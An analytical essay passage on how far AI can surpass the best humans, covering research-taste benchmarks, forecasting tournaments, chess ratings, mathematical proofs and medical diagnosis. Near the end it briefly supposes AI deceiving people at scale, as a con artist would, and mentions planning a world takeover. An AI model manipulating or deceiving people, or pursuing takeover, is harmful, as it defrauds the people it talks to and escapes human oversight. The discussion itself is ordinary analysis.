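AI does worse on the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

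### How quickly AI crosses the human range

AI has not crossed the human range quickly in every domain, as it should have if that range were equally narrow everywhere. In chess, the crossing took about thirty years. Programs were worse than most humans in 1966 and did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

Recent crossings have been much faster. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scored 39% in late 2023. Experts with doctorates scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. Within about a year, models had overtaken them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to above them in one to two years. But this counts only the domains where AI has already passed experts, which makes crossings look faster than they would if the slow domains were included.

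The same paper gives a less complete example, GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Performance roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, but the best 2025 model still fell slightly short of the human experts, whose work graders preferred in just over half of the comparisons.

How quickly a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A graph of the results would show a sudden leap, although the models may already have had part of the ability. The report adds that experts disagree about how soon AI will advance in other specialised domains.

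None of these crossings shows how wide the human range is on a scale of minds. Developers spent far more money and computing power per year on language models in the 2020s than on chess programs in the 1970s, so equal numbers of years don't represent equal gains in ability. Tests such as GPQA also have a maximum score, which limits how far above the experts a model can score.

The forecasters at AI Futures now expect AI to go very quickly from matching the median AI researcher to matching the best. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic and kept only the runs of their model that matched it. In the median case, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for matching the best is February 2027, five months later. Their other methods give dates from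 mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Under the formula, a system that gains standard deviations at a steady rate takes twice as long to get from the best human to the threshold as it took to get from the median to the best. The five months between these dates would be followed by another ten, so AI would reach the superintelligent level in research around December 2027. If AI took thirty years to cross the human range, as it did in chess, it would need another sixty to get from the best human to superintelligence.

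## How much room there is above the best humans

AI Futures requires a superintelligence to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Nothing could meet that standard in tic-tac-toe, because competent people already play perfectly. If most domains were like tic-tac-toe, no mind could far surpass humans in virtually all of them, and Good's and Bostrom's definitions would describe something impossible. Whether a superintelligence is possible under these definitions therefore depends on how far the best people are below the ceiling in each domain, meaning the best performance possible there.

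### What sets a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence: physics, the time that experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance and imprecise measurement, computational complexity, and logic. They add that one can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing. One reason is that a limit may be far above anything people can do. No signal can travel faster than light, but light is about three million times as fast as a nerve impulse, so this limit leaves a lot of room for faster thinking.

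Sometimes, though, the best possible performance is close to the human level. Chance is one cause. A superintelligence would have no advantage in predicting fair coin tosses. Missing information can have the same effect, but only until somebody finds it. If a coin has already landed under someone's hand, anyone who peeks can call it correctly.

Computational hardness is another cause, and its effect depends on how useful a nearly right answer is. Suppose a delivery company's software plans a route that is 1% longer than the shortest one. Finding the shortest route might take an astronomical amount of computing, but it would shorten the trip by only about 1%. With a cipher, a nearly right key is useless. If the key has 128 bits, trying every key at a rate of 10²¹ per second would take about 11 billion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need about 11,000 years. Neither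 machine would read the message in time, so the extra speed doesn't help. But a machine that found a flaw in the cipher might read the message in an afternoon.

Genewein and colleagues note that complexity limits often apply only to the worst cases. Theorists can also be wrong about where the limits are. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It said that the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

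Large cases may still be out of reach. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, which would take the fastest supercomputer thousands of years. But theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments have now lost their support, so the limits they implied may not exist.

In some games, a human may already have reached perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human checkers player, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Today's programs play perfectly, yet they could hardly have improved on his record against the same opponents. Yudkowsky's rule that a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman "or at least optimal" allows for such games. But applying that exception requires knowing the best possible performance, which people rarely know outside simple games.

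### Bad experts or an unpredictable world

Prediction is one of the two abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares require of a superintelligence, and some human experts are bad at it even after decades of practice. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a list of professions in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly.

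People may perform badly in a domain because it has no stable patterns to learn, which would make the ceiling low for machines too. Or the patterns may exist, but people don't get enough feedback to learn them. An intelligence analyst, for example, deals with one unique situation after another and may never find out which judgments were right. A machine that could learn from less feedback, or from far more cases, might do much better. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory.

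Better theory doesn't remove every limit. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow over the period being forecast. If they double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by about twenty. Neil Lawrence, an AI researcher whom Sotala quotes, concludes from this kind of growth that there is a fundamental limit to intelligent decisions.

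Sotala accepts the limit but doubts that people are near it. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the most accurate participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead better than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The superforecasters still had ordinary human memories. People can typically follow only about three causes through six steps in their heads, whereas a computer model can include thousands of variables.

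### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute machines' dominance at chess largely to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real-world tasks. They argue that in many areas chance causes a high "irreducible error", which limits performance, and that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

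Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 80%, the irreducible error is 0.16, and a forecast of 70% adds only 0.01. A small difference between two scores can therefore be a large share of the possible improvement.

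The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks people and AI systems to predict future events. The institute's October 2025 post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gives Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, just behind the superforecasters, to 22nd. The institute expected the models to catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

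They did so a little early. In July 2026, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models and searches for recent news. It still trails the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would trail by at least as much 41% of the time by chance alone.

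By then ForecastBench was using the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| ForecastBench | AI system | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, all questions (Brier score, lower is better) | GPT-4.5: 0.101 | 0.081 |
| July 2026, all questions (Brier Index, higher is better) | Foresight-v3, the fourth-ranked entry: 67.7 | 69.3 |
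| August 2026, questions from prediction markets (Brier Index) | Cassi: 76.6 | 75.6 |

The July scores come from *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, the company that makes Foresight-v3. The August scores come from *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data. *The copier line* also calculates that anyone who copied the market price would have scored 70.9, so the superforecasters and Cassi both improved on the market's forecast by about the same amount.

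The human baseline in these comparisons is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved, so the institute estimates how they would do on the newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and rarely updated. The objection is serious despite the company's interest. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, according to Sotala, teams beat comparable individuals by 0.02 to 0.08 on a version of the Brier score that runs to 2. That is 0.01 to 0.04 on ForecastBench's scale, where the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.02.

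### Against a team of professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because it matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on the same new questions. It uses a form of the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. A score of −20 for the bots means, roughly, that the professionals gave 22% more probability to what happened, since e^0.20 is 1.22. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

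| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Extra probability the professionals gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still do well, but fewer of them now beat every bot. Nine of the ten did in the spring, and only four did in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best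 human forecasters.

The prediction has survived so far, since AI has matched trained humans without clearly passing them. The explanation behind it is harder to test. If the professionals and the bots had both known the true probabilities in the spring, they would have given identical forecasts. Judging by the margin of error that Metaculus reports, their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question, so at least one team was short of the limit. But if the professionals' probabilities had been exactly right, disagreements of that size would have put the bots only about 1.6 points per question behind on average, and the actual gap was 1.25. The results are compatible with people being at the limit, and equally with both teams being well below it and missing the same things.

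More evidence should come soon. If AI scores stop improving now that they have reached the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the ceiling, but continued improvement at the rate of the last two years would mean that people were never near it.

The tournaments also leave out important kinds of forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies conditional questions as another gap, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters. Planners need conditional forecasts because choosing an action means predicting what would happen if they took it.

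### Small edges and large results

An AI could be much better than the best humans at steering even if it is only slightly better at prediction. Poker is very uncertain, yet good players reliably win over time. If someone wins 51% of even bets, their chance of being ahead is only slightly better than even after 100 bets, but about 98% after 10,000. A forecaster who is barely better than the market can therefore become far richer than everyone else by making enough bets and reinvesting the winnings. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A small edge can compound into nearly sixteen doublings like this, though some of the gain may be luck, and founders who lost their money have less reason to mention it.

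Sotala makes the related argument that no mind could work out a complete plan for taking over the world in advance, because too much can happen along the way. Chess masters win without planning the whole game, by responding to each position better than their opponents do.

### Chess ratings and handicaps

World champions usually have ratings of around 2,800, and the strongest chess engines have about 3,600 on the lists that computer-chess enthusiasts maintain. A player with a lead of d rating points should score an average of

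1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99, or 99 points out of 100. This is only a rough guide, because engines now get their ratings almost entirely from games against each other.

Whether 800 points counts as "far" depends on whom we compare the champion with. If the AI Futures rule used rating points and the median professional were rated 2,400, the threshold would be 2,800 + 2 × 400 = 3,600, which the best engines have just reached. If the median were a club player's 1,600, the threshold would be 2,800 + 2 × 1,200 = 5,200, which probably nothing could ever reach.

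Draws limit how far a player's rating can rise above that of today's best engine. A player rated 5,200 would have to score 10,000 points for every point the engine scored against it, and each draw gives the engine half a point. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. Suppose today's engine could draw one game in ten against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 95%, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 rating points. The highest possible rating would then be about 4,110, more than a thousand points below the 5,200 threshold.

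Handicap matches also measure the margin. In January 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who started each with an advantage such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020, Komodo played without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who won the match 5–1. At that point the engine's lead over grandmasters seemed to be worth about a pawn, and clearly less than a knight.

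Komodo played as if its opponent would find the best replies, but the best hope of recovering from a lost position against a human is to make the game as confusing as possible. Programmers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero for handicap games, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Their advantage comes partly from exploiting human weaknesses, so a player can have more room to improve against people than against a perfect opponent. But in a slow game, a grandmaster who started with an extra queen would almost certainly beat even a perfect player.

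### Problems that had defeated the whole profession

Mathematics has no draws and no maximum score, and it has problems that nobody has managed to solve despite trying. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was posed in 1859 and remained unproved until November 2026, when AI helped to prove it. Genewein and colleagues mention other results from around the same time. In one, OpenAI's models proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits on how much quantum computers can speed up calculations.

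On these problems, the AI systems are in effect compared with the whole profession working for decades or longer. That is much closer to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence than any test against individual experts. It is not quite the same, because few mathematicians spend their careers on one problem that seems hopeless. The AI systems had also learned from the profession's published work.

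The famous problems that AI has solved are not a random sample either. P versus NP, perhaps the most important problem in computer science, is still open. A solution also doesn't show how far AI is ahead of people, because those who had not solved the problem by 2026 might have needed one more year or another three centuries. People could still improve on some of the machines' results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

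There is room for a machine to go much further. Logic sets some limits. If a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list it, some statements can't be proved or disproved from it. But even among the statements that can be proved, no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof from a statement's length, so there will be harder theorems to prove however good a mathematician becomes.

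These results also bear on how much better forecasting could get. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so their forecast gets a logarithmic score of −4.3 bits, compared with −1 for a forecast of 50%. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander finds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Chance doesn't explain repeated errors in the same direction, so forecasters had room to improve, at least in this field.

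### How a maximum score distorts the margin

Where a test does have a maximum score, the size of a lead depends on how one expresses it. In a study published in Science, Microsoft compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system got 83% of a set of very hard cases right, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

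The odds of a correct diagnosis are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On the hard cases, the AI's odds were 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, and the physicians' were 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.7.

| Measure of the AI's lead | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 47 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
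| Ratio of correct diagnoses | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Ratio for a perfect system | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Odds ratio | 8.7 | 4.5 |

The AI's lead is larger on the hard cases by every measure, partly because the physicians had more room for improvement there. On the typical cases, even a perfect system would be only 2.1 times as accurate as the physicians, while the AI was 2.3 times as accurate on the hard ones. A rule that required a machine to be three times as accurate as the physicians on typical cases would therefore exclude one that made no mistakes.

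The odds ratio avoids that problem but has the opposite one, because a system's odds of being right grow without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%. If physicians diagnose a common illness correctly 98% of the time, a system that is right 99.9% of the time has about twenty times their odds, but it correctly diagnoses fewer than two more patients in a hundred. The simple difference is probably the most useful measure for a patient with a rare disease, while a hospital with millions of patients might care more about the ratio of errors.

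The true ceiling may also be below 100%, because some patients don't yet show the signs that would identify their illness. We can't tell from the scores alone how many of the typical cases are like this. If none are, the AI gained 33 of the 53 percentage points available above the physicians, or 62%. If 10% are, it gained 33 of 43, or 77%.

Despite the title, the study doesn't measure a lead over the best humans. Its physicians were generalists, and specialists might have done much better on cases in their own fields.

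### Wide, narrow and unknown

Machines have the most room to surpass the best humans where problems can keep getting harder and chance matters little, as in mathematics, programming and probably much of engineering design. They have little room in simple games and in routine tasks that people already do almost perfectly. If a clerk copies 99 forms out of 100 without an error, a machine can get only one more right, though it may do the job a thousand times faster. A machine can therefore meet a definition of superintelligence that counts speed in many domains where it could not meet one that counts only quality.

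It is not known how far AI could surpass the best humans at long-term political forecasting or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in existing experiments had little to lose by being persuaded. In some experiments, participants only said whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

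Con artists talk some people out of their life savings, but we don't know how much better a machine could do, and researchers can't ethically test it. A machine might understand its target more accurately. Sotala cites a 2015 study in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends did. But a target can hang up or ask a relative for advice, which limits even a very skilled persuader.

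How persuasive a machine can be in a single conversation may matter less than how many conversations it can hold. If the best con artist succeeds with one stranger in a thousand, a machine that is no more persuasive but talks to a million people at once would deceive about a thousand of them.
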